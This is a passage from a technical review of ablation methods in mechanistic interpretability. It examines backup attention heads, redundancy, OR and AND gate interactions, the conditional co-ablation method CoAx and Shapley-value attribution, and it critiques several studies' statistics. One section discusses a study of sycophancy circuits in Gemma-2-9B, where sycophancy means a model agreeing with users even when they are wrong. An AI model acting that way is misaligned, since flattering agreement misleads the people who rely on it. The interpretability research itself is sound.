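The paper does not state how many components each joint ablation removed, but a separate count lists 35 Bloat heads across the ten seeds, or 3.5 per model. At an average of 3.1 points each, their single drops sum to about 11 points, and the joint drop is about 4 times that. This ratio is approximate because the number of Bloats varies between seeds and the count leaves out MLP layers. If all four MLP layers were also Bloats in every model, the single drops would sum to about 23 points and the ratio would be 1.9. In another experiment, Ye removed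 only the top two Bloats, which caused a drop of 25.4 points. Two average single drops sum to 6.2 points, so this ratio is also about 4.

On average, the joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops, by about 33 points if each set had 3.5 members. But the result differs greatly between seeds. With seeds 4040 and 6060, removing the Bloats together reduced accuracy to zero, although removing one alone had almost no effect on average. With seed 42, two average single drops sum to 18 points, more than the joint drop of 14, so the interaction has the opposite sign. With seed 456, the drops would be roughly additive if the set had four members.

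The damage from removing one component alone was still a poor guide to which components the sorting models could do without. Removing the top two Heroes lowered performance by 13.9 points, less than removing the top two Bloats. On reversal, removing the Heroes caused the larger drop, 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the Bloats.

Ye concludes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit whose members compensate for one another. But the experiment did not remove random sets of heads for comparison, and removing 3.5 of a model's 16 heads might do a lot of damage whichever heads they are. Ye also selected the Bloats partly because removing each one alone did little damage. Some of those low values are probably luck and would tend to rise if measured again on new lists.

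Ye cites as further evidence of a stable circuit that two particular second-layer heads were Bloats in 6 of the 10 seeds. But 21 of the 40 second-layer heads across all seeds were Bloats, so one would expect any given head number to be a Bloat in about five of the ten seeds by chance.

The Bloats' high gradients are another reason for doubt. Both inputs of a saturated OR gate have a gradient of zero, as the toy transformer in the section on greedy search showed, but the Bloats have large gradients by definition. The comparison is not exact, because Ye measured gradients on weights instead of activations, and at list lengths where the models often fail. Still, Ye computed the gradients from a continuous loss and the drops from a pass/fail score, and under those measurements additive components would also have large gradients and small drops when removed one at a time.

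### Pass/fail metrics make additive parts look redundant

An earlier section showed that a pass/fail threshold can make an additive gate look like an OR gate. In the sorting experiment, this could happen at every position in the list, because each number is scored as right or wrong. Requiring the whole list to be correct does not add to the effect, and may slightly reduce it. If a model gets each of ten numbers right 97% of the time, independently, it gets 74% of lists right. Reducing the rate per number to 96% lowers list accuracy by 7.3 points. Reducing it to 94%, a drop three times as large, lowers list accuracy by 19.9 points, a little less than three times as much. Measuring how far the correct number's logit exceeds its rivals', before and after each ablation, would show how much of the 33-point excess is real.

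*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* includes part of this check. The researchers showed models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour those objects usually are. Removing one of the 21 heads that promote the usual colour in Qwen-VL 7B lowered that colour's logit lead but seldom changed the answer.

Removing all 21 heads together changed 68.4% of answers, while removing the two most influential heads one at a time changed 9.4% and 7.1%. Only 14.5% of the answers changed by the group ablation, or about 10% of all examples, also changed under some single ablation. If answers changed by removing one head also change when all 21 are removed, the two heads must mostly change the same answers. We would expect this if, in a small number of examples, the original answer had such a narrow lead that removing either head could reverse it.

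The remaining test compares the group's effect on the lead with the sum of the single effects. If the two are equal, the heads are additive, and if the group's effect is clearly larger, there is some redundancy as well. The study reports the reduction for single heads but not for the group. Its results therefore show that the effect is spread over many heads, but not that any head can replace another.

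### Joint damage below the sum

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied it in Gemma-2-9B by instructing the model to play people who agree for different reasons. For a persona that agrees out of warmth, they removed attention heads singly and in pairs, and measured how far each removal moved the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence:

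| Heads | Joint KL | Sum of single KLs | Ratio | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9, L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| L26H6, L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| L26H6, L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| L22H9, L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
| L22H10, L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| L22H3, L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

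Jain and colleagues describe the heads in the last three pairs as backups that can substitute for one another. That label is incorrect for removals, because removing two heads that can substitute for each other does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The label would fit a denoising experiment, where the interaction at an OR gate is negative.

The same problem affects a larger test in the study. Removing six important heads together gave a joint KL of 0.0057, about the same as the average for removing one, while their single values summed to 0.0322. Jain and colleagues conclude that the six heads compensate for each other almost entirely. But if each head had the other five as backups, removing all six would have left nothing to compensate and should have done more damage than removing one.

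The last three pairs have ratios below the 0.5 that a two-input AND gate would give, so they aren't simple AND gates either. In these pairs, removing both heads had less effect than removing one. For example, removing L22H3 alone gives a KL of 0.007, but removing L18H5 as well lowers it to 0.002, so the second removal must be undoing part of the first.

Opposing effects would explain this, because KL divergence does not show which way the probabilities move. If one head raises a token's logit and another lowers it by the same amount, removing either head changes the probabilities and removing both leaves them unchanged, without either head being a backup for the other.

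A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let δ be the change that an ablation makes to each token's logit. When the changes are small,

KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

where the variance weights each token by its probability. If two heads A and B simply add their effects on the logits, the joint change is δ_A + δ_B, and

KL(A,B) ≈ KL(A) + KL(B) + Cov(δ_A, δ_B)

The covariance depends on whether the heads push the logits in the same direction. For two heads with effects of equal size, the ratio of the joint KL to the sum is:

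| Effects on the logits | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Identical | 2 |
| Unrelated | 1 |
| Exactly opposite | 0 |

None of these cases involves an interaction. All six ratios in the study fall between 0 and 2, and the KL values are small enough for the approximation to be reasonable. The table could therefore come from additive heads, some pushing in the same direction and some in opposite directions. A signed metric such as the logit difference would separate additive effects from real interactions.

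L22H10 and L22H11 are in the same layer, so removing one cannot change the other's output. This also rules out part of the explanation.

### Inferring redundancy from a null result

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied whether a model that classifies chest X-rays relies on text stamped in the corner of the image. They found a head, L8H10, that attended mainly to the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the text in those images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52. This shows that the text affects the head's attention, but it doesn't establish whether the head affects the diagnosis.

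To test the effect on diagnosis, they ablated the head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays, and then ablated it together with two others:

| Heads removed | All diagnoses changed | Images where L8H10 attended to the corner | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

(The last two figures in the second row imply 21 changed diagnoses out of 200, or 10.5%, slightly more than the reported total.)

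If the heads carried information from the text to the diagnosis, removing them should have affected the first group of images more. It did not, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.532). Muhumuza and Kalenzi nevertheless conclude that the classifier encodes the text redundantly and that other, unidentified components still carry it.

The rise from 5% to 10% doesn't support this, because they don't report the effect of removing either of the other heads alone. If each also changed 5% of diagnoses, the sum would be 15%, more than the joint effect of 10%. If each changed 2.5%, the effects would be additive. The joint effect would exceed the sum only if those two single effects totaled less than 5%.

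The case for choosing these heads is also weak. Muhumuza and Kalenzi included L7H2 and L9H3 because their attention was unusually concentrated, but neither focused on a single image patch nearly as much as L8H10 did, and both attended mostly to nearby patches. The study doesn't show that either head reads the text. Removing three random heads might have changed just as many diagnoses, but the researchers didn't test this.

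More generally, the argument could explain any null result. If removing one head has no selective effect, one can say that another head covers for it, and if removing three has none, one can propose a fourth. A simpler possibility is that the classifier doesn't use the text to diagnose these images. The painted-over images can test this directly, because painting over the text removes it from every component at once, including any hidden backups. If the diagnoses stay the same, a backup has no effect to preserve. If they change, the classifier does use the text, and it would be worth searching for other components that carry it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured how the painting affected attention, but not how it affected the diagnoses.

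### Matched random sets in practice

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) has the best controls of these studies. Wang chose the heads using only the model's weights, not ablation results. For each pair of heads, a score measures how closely the directions one head writes to the residual stream match the directions the other reads from it. Wang connected the pairs with exceptionally high scores and ran a standard clustering algorithm, which divided most of GPT-2 small's heads into five communities.

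One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang tested this community's role in copying with prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can predict only the second block, by copying from the first. The metric, induction gain, is the average prediction loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second.

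Wang then ablated the whole community and several parts of it. Each had its own five random sets, with the same number of heads in every layer:

| Heads removed | Number | Induction gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
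| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The group of 25 heads shows the clearest sign of redundancy. Removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9% and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, which sum to 15.4%, but removing all 25 together destroys 72.9%, an interaction of +57.5 points. General damage is unlikely to explain this, because removing random sets of 25 heads never destroyed more than 3.5%. The induction heads depend on L4H11's information about the preceding token, so the other heads may supply it when L4H11 is removed. The ablations do not identify which of the 24 heads do this.

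The sign of the interaction depends on how one divides the community. Removing the induction heads reduces the model's copying ability by 60.8%, and removing the other 25 heads reduces it by 72.9%. These losses total 133.7%, which is 39 points more than the loss from removing the whole community. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since the model can hardly lose more than 100% of its copying ability, and one would also expect a gap from successive steps in a chain. If one instead divides the community into the induction heads, L4H11 and the other 24 heads, the separate losses total 76.2%, which is 18.5 points less than the loss from removing the whole community. This difference combines a large positive interaction with a large negative one, although Wang cites it as a sign of redundancy.

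To check further for general damage, Wang measured the model's loss on ordinary text, which rose by 0.51 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss), and its loss on each of the two blocks separately. After the ablation, the loss on the first block barely changed, from 12.61 to 12.41, while the loss on the second rose from 0.21 to 11.76. The induction gain therefore disappeared because the model had stopped copying, not because its predictions had become worse everywhere.

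Even here, the controls are limited because there are only five random sets. Removing one of those for the group of 24 caused a 36.1% loss, far more than removing the group itself did. Wang also measured subsets of the community instead of each of its 30 heads, so the summed damage from removing each head alone is unknown.

Matching becomes harder when the chosen set takes up much of the model:

| Model | Community heads | Whole community | Random sets matched by size and layer | Random non-community heads, matched by size only |
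|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in 17 layers, so there aren't enough other heads to fill a random set matched by layer. Half the heads in the matched sets (222 of 443) came from the community, which probably explains why removing those sets did almost as much damage as removing the community. Removing sets without community heads did very little damage, but those sets are spread differently across the layers.

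In GPT-Neo, removing the layer-matched sets destroyed nearly all the copying, even though only 2 of the 32 heads in those sets came from the community. The model appears to be so fragile that removing almost any 32 heads breaks it, and Wang does not count GPT-Neo as evidence. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community raised the first-block loss from 12.56 to 14.73, so some of the damage there is general too.

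GPT-2 medium gives the strongest evidence that something can stand in for the induction heads. Removing its five main induction heads reduced the induction gain by only 4.7%, compared with 60.8% in GPT-2 small. But removing the other 42 community heads reduced it by 75.4%. The five main heads therefore do not make up for the loss of the other 42, so the two groups are not interchangeable inputs of an OR gate.

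### Deciding between the explanations

These cases suggest the following procedure for a set of components that might be redundant:

1. Corrupt the relevant part of the input and check that the output changes. If it doesn't, no component is using that information to produce the behaviour.
2. Choose a continuous, signed metric such as the logit difference, and a second measure for an unrelated ability.
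3. Remove each member alone, then all of them together, and subtract the sum of the single damages from the joint damage.
4. Repeat step 3 on at least 19 random sets matched for size and layer.
5. Remove the members cumulatively, in several different orders, and record the damage after each removal.

The results should look roughly like this:

| Explanation | Single damages | Joint damage | Random sets | Cumulative removal |
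|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | Near zero | Well above the sum | Close to their own sums | No damage until the last member goes |
| Additive | Visible | Close to the sum | Close to their own sums | Each member costs the same in any order |
| AND gate or serial chain | Large | Below the sum, close to the largest single damage | Close to their own sums | The first removal does most of the damage |
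| General damage | Any size | Above the sum | Equally far above their own sums | Damage speeds up, and the unrelated ability also suffers |

Two further checks resolve cases that the table leaves open. A brake, described in the previous section, also produces joint damage above the sum, but removing it alone improves performance. To tell a serial chain from an AND gate, the researcher can remove the earlier component while holding the later one at its clean value. The behaviour returns in a chain, because the later component's output already contains the earlier one's result, but not in an AND gate, because the receiving component still lacks one of its inputs.

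## Removing known components first and then testing the rest

A joint knockout tests a set of components that the researcher already suspects. A researcher who knows only some of the components behind a behaviour can instead remove those first, then ablate every other component one at a time. Removing a backup that did almost nothing in the intact network should now visibly damage the behaviour. Gong and colleagues based a method called conditional co-ablation (CoAx) on this idea and tested it mainly on GPT-2 small's backup heads.

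### Scoring by growth in effect

Let S be the known set, such as the three name movers, and let u be a candidate from the rest of the network. Write z for the model's logits over its whole vocabulary, with a label for whatever the researcher has ablated. CoAx measures the effect of ablating u twice, first with S present and then with S removed:

δ(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

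The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, however important it is. To measure the size of a change v in the logits, Gong and colleagues use

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. This is the same variance that appeared in the approximation to KL divergence in the previous section. Raising every logit by the same amount counts for nothing, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The formula doesn't involve the right answer, so the method works on unlabelled prompts.

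E squares the change, so it ignores direction. If the output were a single number and E were simply the square of the damage, the scores would be:

| Candidate | Damage with S present | Damage with S removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for S | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Irrelevant component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive component | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND partner of S | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brake on S | −0.7 | 0 | −0.49 |

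The brake from the section on backup heads has an interaction of +0.7 with the component it opposes. The sign is the same as a backup's, but CoAx ranks the brake below an irrelevant component.

Ignoring whether a head helps or harms the task can also hide a real backup. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the effect of backup head L11H2 changed from −0.36 (harming the task) to +0.24 (helping it), but the square of its effect fell from 0.13 to 0.06.

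### One backup and one irrelevant component

Gong and colleagues use a small example to show what the second measurement adds. Let q be 1 when the known set S is present and 0 when it is absent. The network also has a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. Suppose the logit of "John" is always 0 and the logit of "Mary" is

2 × [q + (1 − q)b]

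| Ablated | q | b | Logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| n | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S and n | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating the backup, b, changes nothing while S is present, but lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 once S has been removed. With logits of 2 and 0, the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.88 and "John" 0.12, so the size of that change, which is the backup's score, is 0.88 × 0.12 × 2², or about 0.42. The irrelevant component scores 0.

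The expression in brackets equals q + b − qb, the OR-gate formula from an earlier section. CoAx can therefore find saturated inputs as well as dormant backups if the researcher already knows the other input.

This example also proves the paper's first proposition, discussed in the first section, that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network cannot reveal a perfectly dormant backup. Both b and n have activation 1 and single-ablation effect 0. The derivative of the output with respect to b is 2(1 − q), which is 0 when q is 1, and the derivative with respect to n is always 0.

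The proposition applies only to scores computed for each component by itself. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing components with one another, and one method that does this performs well in the tests below.

### What the change in effect adds up

The second proposition explains what CoAx gains by removing all of S at once. Using d for damage, the damage from ablating u after S has gone is

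d(u | S) = d(S and u) − d(S)

An earlier section wrote the damage from any set as a sum of single effects, pair interactions, three-way interactions and so on. If we expand both terms on the right in this way, every term that doesn't involve u appears in both and cancels. The remaining terms are d(u) and the interactions between u and members of S. For a known set of two components, x and y, this gives

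d(u | S) − d(u) = interaction(u,x) + interaction(u,y) + interaction(u,x,y)

The equation is exact and holds for a set of any size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived a similar expansion for noising.

Suppose x, y and u are the three inputs of an OR gate. The pair interactions of u with x and of u with y are both 0, and the three-way interaction is +1. Removing u with only x, or with only y, would not reveal u's role. If x and y are removed first, the damage from removing u rises from 0 to 1.

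The interactions in the sum can cancel. If u is an OR partner of x and an AND partner of y, its interactions with them are +1 and −1. Removing u then does 1 unit of damage whether or not S has been removed, so u scores 0. Such cancellation is less likely when all the members of the known set do the same job.

CoAx also fails when two backups are still unknown and either one is enough to preserve the output. If S contains only x, the other two inputs of the three-way OR gate can each keep it on after x is removed. Removing just one of them therefore changes nothing and both score 0, which is the original problem with one fewer input. Adding the highest-scoring components to S and repeating the search would not help, because neither input has a high score. GPT-2 small's backups compensate only partially, so removing one of them can still have an effect.

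Interactions are symmetric, so the known component can be either the primary or the backup. If a greedy search has kept one chain of a two-chain network, removing that chain reveals the effect of ablating each link in the other. The researcher must keep any part that both chains share out of S, though. If S includes the OR gate, removing S destroys the behaviour, and removing a candidate as well has no further effect.

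### Why the cost is linear

Two of the six runs in the table above, the intact run and the run without S, serve every candidate. Each candidate then needs two runs of its own. For |U| candidates, the total is

2|U| + 2

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so with three name movers in S, 141 candidates remain. CoAx needs 284 runs over the prompts. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would take 568 runs and would still miss the three-way interactions. Testing all pairs of heads would take more than 10,000 runs.

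With 48 prompts, scoring took 5.7 seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. These times don't include the time spent finding S.

### Finding the documented backups

When Gong and colleagues repeated the original knockout, which lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, they also compared joint with summed damage:

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
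|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together causes 1.9 times the sum of their individual damages, while the damage from random sets of the same size was roughly additive. The excess doesn't appear when either group is removed alone. The interaction between the two groups is the joint damage minus the damage from each group, or 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

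Heads other than the backup heads also compensate for the knockout. The backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a slightly larger gain of 1.16. That group includes the negative heads, which suppress "Mary" less once the name movers are gone.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 remaining heads by several scores and checked each ranking against the eight documented backups. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5:

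| Score | Measured in | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact model | 0.93 |
| Size of effect | Model without S | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Best gradient score, change | Both | 0.938 |
| Direct effect on the two names, change | Both | 0.971 |
| Ratio of effects instead of difference | Both | 0.984 |

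Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Applying the same comparison to a gradient score raises it from 0.665 to 0.938. The choice of E matters less, since replacing it with a plain sum of squared logit changes still gives 0.905.

AUC can look high even when many wrong heads rank near the top, because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups. Average precision penalizes those errors more, and a random ranking would score about 0.06. CoAx has an average precision of 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient score in the intact model. Four of the eight documented backups are in its top eight, and six are in its top twenty.

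Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with the sizes of the name movers' outputs across prompts. It requires no ablation, yet its AUC almost equals that of CoAx, which shows how much information the first proposition leaves out.

### How good the answer key is

Wang and colleagues identified the documented backups by their direct effect after removing the name movers. The score closest to this procedure, the change in direct effect on the two names, reaches 0.971. Unlike CoAx, it requires the right and wrong names. Its result also shows that the test favours scores resembling the method that produced the list of backups.

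The list also includes some heads whose backup label is doubtful. As explained earlier, L9H0 and L9H7 cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured almost no change in L10H1 and L10H10. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from two name movers and found no reliable response in L10H1 or L10H6. A method that ranked all eight heads at the top would therefore reproduce some doubtful labels. Some of the heads that CoAx ranks highly may also be backups that the list omits.

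To reduce the circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names, treated the three with the largest direct contributions as primary, and took five weak contributors as likely backups. The three primary heads turned out to be the known name movers. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444. Three of the five likely backups are also on the original list, so the two tests are only partly independent.

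### Checks on other explanations

To check whether removing any three important heads would produce the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of output change and average layer. With these sets as S, AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. CoAx's result therefore depends on which heads are in S as well as on how badly their removal disturbs the model.

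A second possible cause is LayerNorm, the rescaling step, which accounts for some of the compensation after an ablation. Gong and colleagues held its scaling factors at their values from the intact model. This removed noise that rescaling had been adding to the ranking, and AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, while the average score of the other heads fell below zero.

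Depth is a third possibility, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among only the heads in those layers, CoAx still scored 0.909, while single ablation scored 0.691. Replacing outputs with averages or resampled values instead of zeros raised CoAx's AUC to between 0.96 and 0.98.

Removing S completely may not be necessary. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers' outputs in steps of 25% and measured the average damage from ablating a backup head:

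| Reduction in name movers' output | Damage per backup head |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The damage rises in almost a straight line as the output is reduced, which Ahmad and colleagues' account of compensation would predict. Backups that switched on only after a complete failure would instead produce a jump. Halving the output produces about half the growth in damage, so a researcher could use a weaker intervention that keeps the network closer to its normal state.

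### Testing what the selected heads do

Matching a list of labels does not prove that the selected heads compensate for the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore ran three further tests on the top eight heads from each ranking:

- In the freezing test, they removed the name movers but held the eight heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads could not respond. The result is the extra fall in the logit difference.
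- For incompleteness, they kept only a circuit's heads active and removed the name movers from it. The result is the difference between the circuit's fall in performance and the full model's. Without any added heads it was 0.47.
- In the knockout test, they removed the name movers and the eight heads, and compared the logit difference on each prompt with the result of removing the name movers and the documented backups. A smaller distance means a closer match.

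| Heads selected by | Documented backups in the set | Extra loss when frozen | Incompleteness | Knockout distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Size of effect without S | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Best gradient score | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

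The freezing test confirms that the heads CoAx selects respond to the removal of the name movers and that their response supports the answer. It doesn't show that CoAx selects better than other methods, because two rankings with fewer documented backups caused larger losses. Freezing a negative head at its intact output can also cause a large loss, because the head keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the name movers are removed. The ranking by direct effect on the two names often included the negative head L10H7, and freezing that ranking's top eight heads caused a loss of 1.62.

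CoAx roughly halves incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24, and does better than the documented circuit. But ranking heads only by the size of their effect after the knockout gives a score that is lower still, 0.18, even though freezing those heads has almost no effect. Incompleteness compares only a single average, so a method can score well even if it picks the wrong heads.

For this reason, Gong and colleagues also rely on the knockout test, where CoAx comes closer to the documented knockout than the other methods in the table. They call the match close, but CoAx's distance of 0.99 is large given that the documented knockout lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 and random heads have a distance of 1.24. CoAx matches better across the whole output distribution, with a KL divergence from the documented knockout of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

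### Choosing the known set

CoAx completes a partly known circuit, so its usefulness depends on S. On GPT-2 small, an incomplete S worked well, with AUCs of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.94 for one, two and three name movers. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers did more harm, lowering AUC to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Using a different part of the same circuit as S also worked poorly, with AUCs of 0.69 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.36 for the induction heads.

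These results favour removing a small set of components that the researcher is confident about over removing a large set found by an automated search. However, if there are several backups, removing a single known component is enough only when the backups compensate partially. For an exact OR gate with n inputs, S must contain n − 1 of them.

### Results beyond the name movers

No other circuit has a comparable list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues measured compensation directly. They removed a known set, froze one other head at its intact output and recorded the extra loss. They then correlated these losses with CoAx scores from separate prompts, using four known sets and three prompt forms for each:

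| Known set | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.047 to 0.201. A correlation this weak does little to predict how much a given head compensates. Even for the name movers, where CoAx finds most of the listed backups, the correlation is only 0.204. One likely reason for the weak correlation is that freezing a brake causes a loss, but CoAx gives brakes low scores. Another is that most heads have almost no effect, so noise determines their order.

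The final test used eight other models and the task of continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. S was each model's four strongest induction heads. Gong and colleagues removed S with ten more heads and divided the damage by the damage from removing S with ten random heads, so 1 means no better than chance:

| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | Best gradient score | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
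| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

CoAx and the other three methods all beat random selection on all eight models, but CoAx beats the next ten induction heads on only five. Its score averages 6.70 across the six model families, slightly below the 6.86 for the best gradient score, and Qwen accounts for much of both averages.

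This test also doesn't isolate redundancy, because any ten heads whose removal hurts task performance score well, including heads that were already important in the intact model. Comparing the damage from removing S and the ten heads jointly with the sum of the damage from removing S alone and the ten heads alone would show whether the added heads compensate for S, but the study doesn't report that comparison for these models.

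### Averaging over many removal sets

A researcher with no known set can test each component against many different backgrounds instead of one. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, do this with the Shapley value, which came up earlier in connection with gradient scores. It comes from game theory, as a way to divide a group's reward among its members. The value of u is the average improvement when u joins, over all possible orders of adding the components to an empty network:

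φ(u) = average of [V(T and u) − V(T)]

Here V is performance and T is the set of components that came before u. With two inputs, x comes first in half the orders and second in the other half:

| Gate | Gain when x joins first | Gain when x joins second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging finds both inputs of the OR gate without prior knowledge. It also finds the dormant backup that integrated gradients missed, because the backup can produce the whole output when it is added first. But the value is 0.5 for every gate, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether a component has a substitute or which component is the substitute.

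*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) addresses this by scoring interactions separately. For the OR gate, each input gets 1 and the pair gets −1, while for the AND gate, each input gets 0 and the pair gets +1. Scores for pairs have limits too. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) considers a three-input XOR gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Knowing only two inputs doesn't help predict the output, and the Shapley-Taylor score for every pair is zero. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, instead spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, so its scores mix redundancy with other kinds of dependence.

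Most networks have too many subsets of components for Shapley values to be computed exactly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads, for example, have about 2 × 10⁴³. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by removing components in random orders. They stop each order once performance has collapsed, and take further samples mainly for components near the cut-off for the top of the ranking. They applied this method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

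This method can greatly undervalue redundancy in a network that breaks easily. Suppose performance collapses once a random tenth of the components is missing. Both inputs of an OR gate would be in that tenth in only about 1 removal order in 100. In the other 99, the network fails before both inputs are removed. An additive component would be in that tenth in 1 order in 10. CoAx avoids this problem by testing every candidate in one chosen background, where the rest of the network still works.

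In a small enough network, averaging does reveal components that single ablation misses. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. Removing one of its neurons had almost no effect, yet that neuron ranked first by Shapley value over 1,000 sampled orders. Single ablation may have missed it because helpful and harmful effects cancelled, rather than because of an OR gate. The neuron had one very helpful connection, to itself, and one harmful connection from an input, and removing the whole neuron removes both.

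Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to the 256 experts (interchangeable blocks that process different tokens) of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%, about as much as removing one high-value expert. They suggest that the 70 may be redundant, but removing them would also do little damage if each contributed little. If those experts could replace one another, removing all 70 should reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, and the study doesn't make that comparison.

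## Combining noising and denoising to find both inputs

Conditional co-ablation works only if a researcher already knows part of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Because noising misses inputs to OR gates and denoising misses inputs to AND gates, they search for a circuit with each and compare the two results.

### Classifying edges by which search finds them

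The method labels each edge according to which search keeps it:

| Search that keeps the edge | Label |
|---|---|
| Noising only | AND |
| Denoising only | OR |
| Both | Additive |

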